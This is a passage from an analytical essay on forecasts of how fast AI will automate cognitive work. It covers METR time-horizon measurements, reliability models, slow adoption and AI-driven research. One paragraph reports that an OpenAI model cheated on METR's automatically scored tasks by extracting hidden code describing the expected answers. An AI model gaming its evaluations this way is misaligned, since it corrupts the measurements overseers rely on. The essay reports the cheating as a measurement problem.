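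The main argument for a higher figure is that developers already have a lot of compute that today's methods may use inefficiently. One commenter on the review report expected language models to become good enough to help researchers test many more ideas and discover an architecture that reasons far better with much less data and compute. Because the chips for it would already exist, progress would suddenly depart from the trend. The review's author agreed that a breakthrough in abstract reasoning would have this effect and disagreed only about how soon it would come.

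On the other hand, new methods often start out worse than the ones they replace and overtake them only after years of refinement. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, so nobody saw its full value until developers had spent several years building larger transformers. Competitors can also copy a promising method while it is still improving, which spreads the gains over time. This argument is weaker now than in 2017, because developers have far more compute and a company that finds a better method can try it in a very large training run within months.

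A figure of 6% therefore seems low to anyone who thinks an important idea is still missing, since compute is probably accumulating while researchers look for it. The figure is easier to defend for someone who thinks reasoning models were that idea. The gains from reasoning models were large, but developers have spread them over two years and several generations of models, and AI still could not do most cognitive work a year after the first ones appeared.

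## Reliability on long and unattended tasks

An AI that usually does a task well may still need a person to check all its work. If it gets most tax returns right but sometimes makes a costly mistake, an accounting firm will still pay an accountant to check every return. The AI makes the accountant faster but doesn't replace them. The reliability objection is that benchmarks mostly measure how often AI succeeds, and that it may take years to go from AI that usually succeeds to AI whose work nobody has to check.

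Davidson's model has no stage at which AI can do a task but not reliably, since AI can do a task as soon as the largest training run exceeds the task's training requirement. But his Open Philanthropy report defines AI as readily able to do a task only if firms would profit from using it, so a defender can say that the requirement already includes whatever reliability the task needs. That leaves open how much the need for reliability raises the requirement, and whether it raises it more for some tasks than for others.

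Average success is the share of all attempts that succeed, while consistency is how often repeated attempts at the same task give the same result. An AI that always solves half of its tasks and never solves the rest has the same 50% average as one that solves every task half of the time. A firm can safely hand the first AI the tasks it always solves, once it learns which those are, but it can't leave the second AI unattended on any task.

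How reliable AI must be at a job depends on how much work undetected errors create. Suppose a task takes a person an hour, checking the AI's version takes 20 minutes, and an unnoticed mistake takes 30 hours to fix. If AI fails 10% of the time, a person who checks every result and redoes the failures spends an average of 26 minutes per task, which saves more than half the labour. Without the check, fixing mistakes would take an average of three hours per task. Skipping the check saves time only when AI fails less than about 1.1% of the time.

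Long tasks make low failure rates hard to reach. If a task has 20 steps, each step succeeds 95% of the time and any mistake ruins the result, AI completes the whole task only 36% of the time. To complete it 99% of the time, AI would have to get each step right 99.95% of the time.

### Measuring how long a task AI can complete

METR, a non-profit research organisation, produces the best-known measurements of AI on long tasks. It summarises each system by its time horizon, the length of task that the system would complete at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a human expert needs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do the tasks and averages the times of their successful attempts, using estimates where it has no reliable times. The AI then attempts each task about six times on its own, and a program scores the results.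 METR fits a curve of success rate against task length and finds the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%. When an AI can do a task, it usually finishes several times faster than a person, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that it works alone for eight hours.

| System | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, original tasks | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 4 |
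| Claude Opus 4.5, original tasks | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 11 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, larger set of tasks | at least 16 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes | at least 5 |

METR added Opus 4.5 in December 2025 and Mythos Preview in May 2026. The newer system's 80% horizon was shorter than the older one's 50% horizon, so on these figures AI took more than four months to go from succeeding half of the time to succeeding 80% of the time on tasks of the same length. The comparison is rough because METR enlarged its set of tasks between the two measurements. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 systems on the larger set, most of the new horizons fell within the old margins of error, but those margins are wide. For Opus 4.5's 50% horizon, the margin runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR also considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks.

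METR's time-horizon tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are self-contained and can be scored by a program. METR found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) adds that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for work that involves looking at a computer screen. METR also warns that not every task shorter than a system's 50% horizon should be delegated to it, because some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double automation, since the remaining failures may be more complicated and take people longer to fix.

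Automatic scoring can fail too. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours when it counted the cheating attempts as failures, more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and 71 hours when it left them out. The last estimate had an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours, and METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement.

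*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. AI kept improving exponentially on some abilities but remained weaker at judgement than at coding. For example, METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

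### If the chance of failure were constant

METR does not publish 99% horizons. To measure one, it would need about 300 very different tasks of each length, with almost no faulty tasks among them. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of a scoring mistake, every system would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero. Estimating a 99% horizon therefore requires an assumption about how success rates fall as tasks get longer.

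The simplest assumption is that AI has the same chance of failing in each minute of work, measured in human time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that this fitted METR's early results about as well as METR's own curve. Success then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. If AI completes a one-hour task half of the time, it completes a two-hour task a quarter of the time. The horizon for any success rate p follows from the 50% horizon:

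horizon at p = 50% horizon × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

The next table applies this formula and assumes that horizons double every four months, which is close to recent estimates of the trend.

| Required success | Horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | Doublings behind | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/3.1 | 1.6 | 7 months |
| 90% | 1/6.6 | 2.7 | 11 months |
| 99% | 1/69 | 6.1 | 2 years |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 9.4 | 3 years |

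When Ord wrote, task horizons were doubling about every seven months, so he estimated a delay of about four years for 99% reliability. A shorter doubling time would shorten this delay proportionally.

A constant failure rate fits Opus 4.5 badly. Given its 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, its 80% horizon should have been 93 minutes, but METR measured 27. The ratio between the two horizons was therefore about 11 instead of 3.1. Ord gave up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton had fitted a curve that allows the chance of failure to change during a task. In his fits, the risk fell as the task went on for every system. A falling risk implies more success on very long tasks and less on short ones than a constant rate does.

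Hamilton's curve uses a number k, about 0.6 for most AI systems, to describe how the risk changes. A k of 1 gives the constant rate, and any other value raises the ratios in the table to the power 1/k. With a k of 0.6, the 80% horizon is 6.6 times shorter than the 50% horizon, which is closer to Opus 4.5's result but still well short of it. The 99% horizon is about 1,160 times shorter, so the delay grows from two years to 3.4. But METR's own curve fits the data slightly better and predicts a 99% horizon 20 times longer than Hamilton's, which would bring the delay back to about two years. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain", and the 20-fold difference between two curves that fit almost equally well supports him.

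Part of Opus 4.5's large ratio may come from how it was measured. METR's curve has only two parameters, so a system that improves on very long tasks can appear to get worse at the 80% level. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 METR tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Within that range, a small change in ability can move a horizon a long way, and Opus 4.5's 27-minute horizon is just inside it.

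Estimates of the 80% horizon also depend heavily on the statistical method. Moss (2026) argued in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR's estimates were about ten times too long because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty. For what was probably Opus 4.5, he estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes on a task of typical difficulty and about 5 minutes on a task picked at random, compared with METR's 42 minutes. METR researchers replied that their method already allows for most of this variation, and Moss withdrew his description of their method but not his estimate. A statistician who works with METR used a similar approach and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's.

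### Random slips and missing abilities

The risk of failure may seem to fall during a task only because the data mix easy and hard tasks. Suppose AI has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of the tasks and 8 hours on the others. The constant-rate model holds exactly for each kind, but on all tasks together the 50% horizon is about 90 minutes and the 80% horizon about 20 minutes. The ratio is then 4.5, instead of the 3.1 that the constant-rate model predicts. A wider spread of difficulty makes the ratio larger. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's success curves can't rule out a risk that rises within each task.

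If AI failed through random slips, repeated attempts at the same task would often have different results. Nguyen and Fithian found that all attempts had the same result for 83% of AI-task pairs, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent. METR reports a similar pattern for GPT-5 on tasks close to its 50% horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

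Zhao uses such repeated attempts to estimate that the risk of failure rises during a task for the five strongest systems in METR's original data, as it would if early mistakes caused later ones. The estimate relies on assumptions that can't be verified from the data. On METR's larger set of tasks, the result disappears when Zhao uses only tasks with measured human times. The estimated risk might also rise because tasks get harder for AI faster than they get longer for people.

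If a system fails mostly on particular tasks, a firm can find out which tasks to hand over, and AI may already be dependable on some long tasks. But the remaining failures look more like missing abilities than bad luck, so repeating the attempt won't remove them.

### Whether reliability keeps up with capability

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced METR's method, found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but doubled at nearly the same pace, every 204 days rather than every 207. On this evidence, the 80% horizon stays a fixed number of doublings behind the 50% horizon, and METR expects the same at higher success rates. The pace of growth is the best-established part of METR's results. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion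 times and found that the doubling time changed by at most 10%, although the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures reliability separately from accuracy, assessing consistency across repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether a system's confidence matches its results) and safety. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, but their reliability improved more slowly than their accuracy. Larger models were often less consistent but usually better on the other measures. The study concludes that better task performance may not be enough to make systems dependable.

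The two findings are compatible. For example, one AI might always solve two of ten tasks and never solve the other eight, while a stronger AI solves each of the ten 60% of the time. The stronger AI's average success rate is three times as high, but it is less consistent. METR's horizons would show a large improvement, because they average over tasks and attempts. A firm that needs to leave the AI unattended might still prefer the first one, at least for the two tasks it always solves.

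In a preprint cited by Zhao, Merlet Echavarría measures consistency on METR's data and finds that the horizon at which an AI succeeds four times in a row half of the time is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If horizons double every four months, that is a delay of about five months. If every task had the same constant chance of failure per unit of time, the horizon would be four times shorter and the delay would be eight months.

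Most of these results come from tasks that a program can score. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports large gains in unaided success on the company's own research tasks during 2026. However, Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's 80% time horizon grew far more slowly than forecasts based on METR's data imply.

### Buying reliability with more computation

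A defender of Davidson's model can reply that running an AI takes little compute compared with training it, so developers can make it more reliable by running it more. One copy can do the work while others check it and try again when it fails. In the example with 20 steps, suppose a checker notices every mistake as it happens and the AI gets one more try at that step. Each step then succeeds 99.75% of the time, and the whole task succeeds 95% of the time instead of 36%, for about 5% more work plus the compute used for checking.

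Retrying whole tasks also works if attempts are independent and checking is perfect. An AI that succeeds half the time has a 99% chance of producing at least one correct result in seven attempts. If Davidson is right that there would be enough computing power to run trillions of copies, there would easily be enough for seven attempts per task.

But GPT-5's attempts were far from independent. If it succeeds half of the time on the group of tasks with mixed results, its average success rate across the three groups is 50%. Seven attempts with a perfect checker raise this to only 66%, and further attempts add almost nothing, because GPT-5 never solves the last third of the tasks.

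An imperfect checker makes retries risky. Suppose the checker accepts every correct result and one in ten wrong ones, and the AI retries until a result is accepted or it has made seven attempts. On tasks the AI can't do, each attempt is another chance for a wrong result to get through. Compared with a single attempt, the share of tasks done correctly rises from 50% to 64%, but the share with an undetected error rises from 5% to 20%. If undetected errors cost much more than the work itself, the firm is better off with a single attempt.

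Letting several copies of an AI system vote avoids the need for a checker, but it raises accuracy only when each copy is usually right, and lowers it when each is usually wrong. Five independent copies that are each right 60% of the time give a correct majority 68% of the time, but if each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 32% of the time. Adding AI systems from other developers helps only if they fail on different tasks.

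The method therefore works best in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and worst where a mistake shows up only months later. The cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that even automatic tests can be unreliable. Firms can have people check the results instead, at a cost that depends on how they organise the work.

### Tasks that last for months

If the hardest tasks require training on problems that last weeks or months, Davidson expects a gap of more than 5 OOMs instead of 4. At 0.5 OOMs a year, crossing it would take more than 10 years instead of 8.

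The gap could widen because practice on longer tasks may take more computation. A month of work is about 167 hours. If an attempt uses computation in proportion to the human time a task takes, one attempt at a month-long task uses about 167 times as much as one at an hour-long task, or 2.2 OOMs more. If practice also accounts for most of the computation in training, and AI needs as many attempts at long tasks as at short ones, a gap that would otherwise be 4 OOMs becomes 6.2 OOMs, which would take more than 12 years to cross.

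The extra computation needed for long tasks nearly disappears if skills learned on short tasks carry over to them. With a hundredth as many attempts at the month-long tasks, the gap grows by only 0.2 OOMs. The rise in horizons is weak evidence that skills do carry over. Nguyen and Fithian put GPT-4's 50% horizon at about 4 minutes, and Mythos Preview's is at least 240 times longer. But developers also spent much more on training over the same period, so the trend doesn't show how much of the extra computation the longer tasks required. METR's tasks are also self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve working with others.

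Learning a task can take waiting time as well as computation. If each attempt requires a week's wait for a customer's response or a laboratory result, and the AI must learn from one round of attempts before starting the next, 50 rounds take almost a year. More chips would allow more attempts in each round but would not shorten the rounds.

### Different standards at the start and the end

If every task requires a 99% success rate, rather than the 50% the forecaster assumed, then on the constant-rate model both the 20% milestone and full automation come two years later, and the interval between them stays the same. The interval gets shorter if AI is speeding up its own development by the end of it. For example, the six extra doublings might delay the 20% milestone by two years but full automation by only one, which would make the interval a year shorter.

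The interval between automating the first tasks and the last ones grows if the last ones require higher reliability. If AI can take over the first 20% of tasks at an 80% success rate but needs 99% for the last ones, the difference is 4.5 doublings of the time horizon, or a year and a half. With Hamilton's curve and a k of 0.6, it is 7.5 doublings, or two and a half years. Adding this to Davidson's median of about three years gives 4.5 to 5.5 years. This assumes that horizons keep doubling every four months and that the trend on METR's tasks applies to the rest of the economy. If a doubling took seven months, the added time would be 2.6 to 4.4 years.

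The last tasks to be automated may require stricter standards of reliability. Tasks whose mistakes are hard to notice are difficult to train on, because nobody can score the attempts, and difficult to check afterwards. Long projects also have more places to go wrong. But harder tasks don't always require more reliability. Checking a prescription takes a pharmacist a few minutes but requires extreme reliability, while a researcher can spend months on a project that everyone expects may fail.

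The need for reliability could also shorten the interval by delaying its start. If a task takes ten minutes and checking the result takes eight, a firm gains little from an AI that needs checking. Much of the work that AI could otherwise do early may be like this. AI would then reach the 20% milestone only when it was reliable enough to work unchecked, and by then it might already be able to do most of the harder tasks.

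## Fitting AI into existing work

Even an AI reliable enough to work unchecked has to fit into organisations designed for human workers. Most jobs combine many tasks, and AI that does a few of them well may save little until someone redesigns the job around it. That redesign requires managers' attention, new software, the trust of staff and customers, and sometimes a change in the law. According to this objection, it will take years or decades, however fast AI improves.

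Suppose an insurer takes ten days to settle a claim, including two hours for a clerk to read documents. If AI reads them in a minute, the customer still waits almost ten days, because the claim spends the rest of the time waiting for a repair estimate or a manager's signature. The insurer gains far more if AI settles simple claims on arrival and people handle only the unusual ones. But then managers must decide which claims are simple, engineers must connect the AI to the payment system, and lawyers must work out who is responsible for a wrong refusal.

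Davidson's Open Philanthropy report cites a 2018 study by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, which found that machine learning could do some tasks in most occupations but could take over few occupations completely. The study also found that firms usually had to redesign jobs to benefit. It predates today's language models, so AI can probably do more of each job now, but the finding about redesign has held up better.

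### The case for slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University made the best-known case for slow change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They forecast that AI's transformative effects will come "on the timescale of decades" (quoted in *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay). In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say they would expect slow effects even if capabilities kept advancing rapidly.

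They divide the path from invention to impact into four stages, each with its own limit on how fast it can go. Researchers develop a capability, companies build products with it, individuals learn to use the products, and finally organisations and laws adapt. The last stage is the least predictable, because many parties have to change together. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are plain.

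In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides about the essay, Narayanan compares AI adoption to the electrification of factories. Early adopters often replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine, so they gained little. The big gains came decades later, after factories gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor to suit the work.

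Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI often speeds up the wrong part of a process. Earlier software has already made many routine steps quick, so the remaining delays tend to come from regulation or other factors that AI can't change. Competition can also cancel the gains. If AI lets both sides in a lawsuit file twice as many documents, neither side is better off and the court has more to read.

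Their evidence is mostly about how little people use AI. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI* cites a survey in which 39.6% of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI by late 2024. Narayanan compares a similar figure with an estimate that people used it for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. The *Guide* adds that almost a year after reasoning models appeared in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on a given day.

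That last figure is also evidence for the other side. OpenAI's GPT-5 chooses automatically when to use a reasoning model, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that this dramatically increased the use of reasoning models. Because the product changed, users did not need to spend years learning a new habit. Barriers that come from users' habits can disappear quickly in this way, but a licensing law is a different kind of barrier.

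Medicine is a better example for the critics. According to Prospect, a British magazine, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has hired 55% more radiologists. So a hospital can adopt a lot of AI without needing fewer specialists. The reason is unclear. Each model may do only a small part of the job, or the hospital may be reading many more scans.

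*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the original essay, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier technologies. The important difference for adoption time is that an electric motor could not redesign the factory around it, whereas a capable AI could write an insurer's payment software, redraft its procedures and train its clerks. Adoption might therefore take ten years for weak AI and much less for strong AI.

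Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that AI can't remove external limits by improving its own design. They are probably right about legislatures and courts, but less so about software and training, which make up much of the cost of redesign. They also admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build better AI systems.

### Necessary and actual delays

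In Davidson's simulation, AI starts doing a task as soon as it can, so the model allows for slow adoption only through the one-year limit in his definition of "readily". His Open Philanthropy report distinguishes the actual delay from the necessary delay, which is the time firms would need if they made the change a priority. The definition requires the necessary delay to be less than a year but sets no limit on the actual delay. If the insurer could reorganise its claims department in eight months but takes six years, AI could readily do the work for all six of those years. AI can't yet readily do the work if the reorganisation would take three years however hard the insurer tried.

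Slow adoption can still lengthen the capability interval if it means AI developers get less help from AI. In Davidson's best-guess simulation, the interval is about 12 years if AI does none of the work of improving chips and algorithms, and about 5 years if it takes over that work without delay. These figures suggest that slow adoption in these fields could add at most 7 years. If it cancelled a quarter of that reduction, the interval would be a little under 7 years, close to the result of Davidson's general 30% correction, which would turn 5 years into 6.5.

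The 7-year limit depends on investors continuing to pay for larger training runs even if few customers use the results. Davidson thinks impressive demonstrations might attract the money, but disappointing sales would make this harder. In the simpler calculation, where the interval is 8 years, world spending on chips doubles every three years, which contributes 0.1 of the 0.5 OOMs a year. If spending stopped growing because customers weren't buying, the crossing would take 10 years.

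Slow adoption might also limit what developers learn. *Lab vs. Life* asks in its subtitle whether AGI might be impossible to develop "in an Ivory Tower". If Reed is right that AI must learn most jobs by doing them, the last tasks can't become automatable until firms let AI try them.

The model also assumes that workers whose tasks AI takes over immediately move to other useful work, including AI research. Davidson writes in his summary that this assumption matters more if AI takes over whole jobs than if it takes over parts of them, since in the second case people spend more time on the rest of the job. Slow redesign of work therefore helps the forecast slightly in this respect, because it leaves more people in jobs they already know.

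### Longer delays for weaker AI

Suppose AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks in year 0 and all of them in year 8. The table keeps those dates fixed and shows when AI would actually be doing the work under different hypothetical delays.

| Delay at 20% | Delay at 100% | Actual use reaches 20% | Actual use reaches 100% | Impact interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | year 0 | year 8 | 8 years |
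| 10 years | 10 years | year 10 | year 18 | 8 years |
| 10 years | 3 years | year 10 | year 11 | 1 year |
| 3 years | 10 years | year 3 | year 18 | 15 years |

In the third row, adoption starts slowly, so AI does little of the world's work for a decade and then takes over the remaining 80% of cognitive tasks within a year. Davidson considers this pattern plausible because stronger AI should require less rearrangement of work and make that rearrangement more worthwhile. Because the delay is longer at the start than at the end, it shortens the impact interval by 7 years. Measuring from actual use at 20% to the *ability* to do everything would give minus 2 years, because AI could do every task in year 8, two years before it was doing 20% of them.

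The fourth row fits the view that institutions are the main obstacle. Firms can use AI for drafting and bookkeeping fairly soon, but courts, hospitals and governments may resist for much longer. AI then does 20% of the work early and takes 15 more years to finish. The third row is the better guide if delays fall as AI improves, and the fourth is better if professional bodies and laws protect the last tasks most strongly. Each could be true of different industries, and the slowest industries would then determine when AI did all the work.

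All four rows assume that firms could have adapted within a year and chose not to. If the early delay was partly unavoidable, the capability interval changes too. Suppose redesigning work for the first 20% of tasks takes at least four years in year 0, and this minimum falls by half a year each year as AI gets easier to use. The minimum reaches one year in year 6, so AI can't *readily* automate 20% of tasks until then. If the date for the last tasks is still year 8, the capability interval is 2 years instead of 8.

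### Partial automation and a narrower gap

Davidson narrows the effective FLOP gap partly because of unavoidable delays, since a firm that can't easily hand over part of a job gains little until AI can do nearly all of it. In his toy example, there are 100 small tasks, each job involves 90 of them, and employers can't use AI in a job until it can do 80 of those 90. AI reaches that point for a typical job when it has learned about 89 of the 100 tasks. If the tasks follow the shape of Davidson's best-guess curve, where the last 11% take about 0.5 OOMs of effective compute, AI would go from almost no automation to full automation in about a year. It would take 8 years if employers could use each skill as soon as AI had it.

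This example is deliberately extreme, and experience with current AI doesn't support it well. Programmers found AI useful when it could only suggest the next few lines of code, and doctors use it to transcribe their notes without letting it make diagnoses. Employers have not had to wait until AI could do 80 of every 90 tasks. But these early uses were the easiest to separate from the rest of the job, and the next 20% of tasks may be much harder to separate from the work around them.

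Firms can also avoid the difficulty by changing the job instead of automating it piece by piece. Online shops, for instance, let customers search and pay for themselves, which made most of a shop assistant's tasks unnecessary. The *Takeoff speeds report* notes that AI may make similar changes possible, which would start the interval earlier. Davidson adds that there would be much more time for such changes if the gap took many decades to cross, but on his figures AI crosses even a large gap in less than 20 years.

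The effect of difficult partial automation on the interval therefore depends on how early firms find ways around it. If they don't find them early, the interval starts later and is shorter. The reduction is large in the toy example, but its real size is unknown. Davidson allows for this effect in his estimate of 4 OOMs, but he doesn't say how much larger the estimate would be without it.

### How automating one task helps with the next

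A fixed training requirement for each task also leaves out how automating one task can make others easier to automate. If AI starts reading claims forms, the insurer has a reason to put every form in the same format, which also makes the forms easier for AI to check. Davidson's Open Philanthropy report lists this dependence on "nearby" tasks as a weakness of his measure, but the model doesn't include it.

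A simple calculation shows how it could change the interval. Suppose that at the 20% milestone the last tasks require 1 OOM more effective compute than the model says, because the workplaces around them still suit only people. As firms automate and standardise, this requirement falls by 0.2 OOMs a year, and it eventually drops below the model's figure. Effective compute rises by 0.5 OOMs a year, so it closes in on the requirement at 0.7 OOMs a year:

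years to full automation = (gap + 1) ÷ 0.7

| Effective FLOP gap | Fixed requirements | Requirements that fall as firms automate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM | 2 years | 2.9 years |
| 2.5 OOMs | 5 years | 5 years |
| 4 OOMs | 8 years | 7.1 years |
| 8 OOMs | 16 years | 12.9 years |

Short intervals get longer because firms have little time to standardise anything, and long intervals get shorter because firms have plenty of time to do so. The numbers are invented, but any similar assumptions would move the shortest and longest intervals closer to the middle.

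This effect depends on what firms do, unlike most of Davidson's capability measure. If firms change nothing in the first three years, the requirement doesn't start to fall until year 3, and crossing a gap of 4 OOMs takes 8 years again instead of 7.1. Slow adoption would then lengthen the capability interval as well as the impact interval. The delay is small in this example but would be longer if standardisation had a larger effect. Davidson's disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is substantive here, because a forecaster who expects firms to change slowly should also expect the last tasks to stay hard for longer.

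### Measuring adoption

Forecasts based on surveys of how many firms use AI are sensitive to small errors in the figures. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first and fastest in the middle. Suppose 20% of a country's firms use AI one year and 25% the next. An S-curve through these two figures would reach 50% a little under four years after the second survey and 80% a little under nine years after it. If the first figure had been 21%, the curve would reach 50% about a year later.

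Such surveys also count firms instead of work, so a company that uses a chatbot to write its advertisements counts the same as one that has rebuilt its accounts department around AI. They are therefore a poor guide to when AI will do 20% of cognitive work. If AI assists with 3.5% of working hours, the top of the range that Narayanan cites, that share would have to double about two and a half times to reach 20%, and people would still be doing part of the work in those hours.

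Surveys of individual workers have a similar problem. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but the survey counted uses such as transcribing dictated notes. About 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. That small rise fits their view that AI adoption is slow, but the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so doctors may use the AI of 2026 quite differently.

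Profits are weak evidence in either direction. A count of firms that report some effect on profit doesn't measure the size of the effect, so it wouldn't change if firms that already benefited were now benefiting ten times as much. Profits may also stay flat when AI works well. If every insurer settles claims more cheaply, competition may force them all to cut prices, and customers will get most of the gain. Firms that have only just started using AI also wouldn't expect to see much effect on profit yet.

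Making one task much faster can increase a firm's output by far less. Suppose coding is 40% of the work of producing a software release. If AI makes coding three times as fast and the other steps take as long as before, the firm produces only 36% more releases. Even instant coding would raise releases by only 67%. To get more, the firm would have to speed up or remove other steps, such as deciding what to build, testing it and getting approval.

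A firm that counted only how much code its programmers wrote would overestimate the gain from AI. The count doesn't show whether the new code was useful or how much time colleagues spent checking it. Software has few legal barriers and many workers who like new tools, so if redesigning work around AI is slow there, it will probably be slower in insurance or medicine.

Adoption, profits and output don't directly measure what AI could *readily* do. When a firm doesn't use AI for a task, AI may be unable to do it, or the firm may not have made the change a priority, and the two cases look the same in a survey. New companies would be more informative because they have no old workflows to replace. If a new insurer needed a tenth as many people as an established one to handle the same number of claims, AI could already readily do most of the work, and the established insurer would just be slow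 to adopt it. If the new insurer needed nearly as many people, the obstacle would be AI's limited ability to do the work.

### What each side is measuring

Narayanan and Kapoor forecast when AI will change the economy, whereas Davidson's three-year figure concerns when it could, so both forecasts could come true. The *Takeoff speeds report* describes a case in which AI goes from today's abilities to AGI in a month, but physical and other bottlenecks then keep it from affecting the world economy for decades.

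Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of "decades" is also hard to turn into an interval, because it has no clear start or end. They say the world in 2027 will look much like 2025, but they decline to describe 2035 or 2045, arguing that people's choices could still lead to very different futures. The decades could fall before AI does 20% of cognitive work, between 20% and 100%, or both. Only time spent between 20% and 100% would lengthen the impact interval.

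Davidson thinks AI's impact probably matters more than its capabilities, but he trusts his capability forecasts more. To forecast impact, he would also have to guess how much regulation, missing equipment and tedious integration work would slow AI down. He concedes that capability measures are much harder to track and might describe his growth model better than the real world. After several years of AI use in business, researchers can count the firms that use it, but they still can't say what percentage of cognitive tasks AI could readily automate.

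The definition is least clear when the law is the obstacle. Suppose AI can write prescriptions as well as any doctor, but only a licensed human may sign them. A hospital can't change that within a year by making it a priority, so on a literal reading of "readily", AI can't readily do the task. Full automation would then have to wait for the law to change, and the capability interval could last for decades. But in Davidson's own scenarios, regulation holds back AI's impact while its capabilities advance rapidly. On that reading, the same law lengthens only the impact interval and doesn't change his three-year figure.

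## Limits inside AI research and the speed-up from automation

A law that reserves prescriptions for doctors has little effect on AI laboratories, where nobody needs a licence to write code or run an experiment. The model's short interval depends on AI helping with its own development, which cuts the interval from about 12 years to about 5 in Davidson's best-guess simulation. Limits that apply in hospitals and law firms but not in laboratories leave most of that help in place, while limits inside the laboratories could lengthen the interval by up to 7 years.

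### Where AI's help enters the model

Better algorithms raise the effective compute of the largest training run, and the resulting AI can take over more research tasks. Better algorithms also let the same chips run more copies of AI on the tasks it already does. Both effects produce more research, which improves the algorithms again. AI speeds up research on chips in a similar way. In the rest of the economy, it raises world output, which leaves more money for chips.

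In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson estimates when AI starts to contribute more than growing human effort. In the simplest version of his model, AI's contribution to the growth of software research is the share of tasks it does multiplied by the growth rate of effective compute. If effective compute grows at 100% a year and human research effort at 25%, AI contributes more once it does about 25% of the tasks. The threshold is about the same for chip research and about 45% for spending on chips, which depends on the whole economy. Davidson expects bottlenecks to raise these figures somewhat.

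In the same equations, if AI does half of the cognitive tasks in every field, it adds about 0.27 OOMs a year to the growth of effective compute through software research and about 0.11 through the wider economy. Keeping AI out of every hospital and law firm would remove only part of the 0.11. Chip research could contribute more than software research or the wider economy, since FLOP per dollar has historically doubled about five times for each doubling of cumulative research, but factories need time to make the new chips.

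*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) gives a median of 4.3 years for AI to go from 20% to 100% of tasks in software and hardware research, compared with 2.9 years for tasks in the general economy. The research figure is longer because, in many of the simulations, AI is already doing most AI research when it reaches 20% of tasks in the general economy. A limit on automated research would therefore delay the start of the general-economy interval as well as its end.

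### Tasks that people still have to do

The speed-up from AI is limited as long as people still do some of the research. If AI writes code instantly but people choose the experiments, research can go no faster than they choose them.

Davidson's model describes this with a substitution parameter, ρ, which measures how well extra output on one task makes up for too little on another. At zero, extra output on the automated tasks always helps, though less and less. Below zero, the remaining tasks set a ceiling. Suppose research consists of many equally important tasks, AI does a share *x* of them in unlimited quantity, and the researchers move to the rest. Research output then rises by at most:

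maximum speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

With Davidson's setting of −0.5, the exponent is 3. One of the three factors of 1 ÷ (1 − x) comes from people concentrating on fewer tasks, and the other two come from the abundance of AI's work. The table compares this with the critic's setting of −1.25 and with the extreme case in which this abundance adds nothing and AI only saves people time.

| Share of research tasks automated | ρ = −0.5 | ρ = −1.25 | AI only saves time |
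|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 times | 1.5 times | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 8 times | 3.5 times | 2 times |
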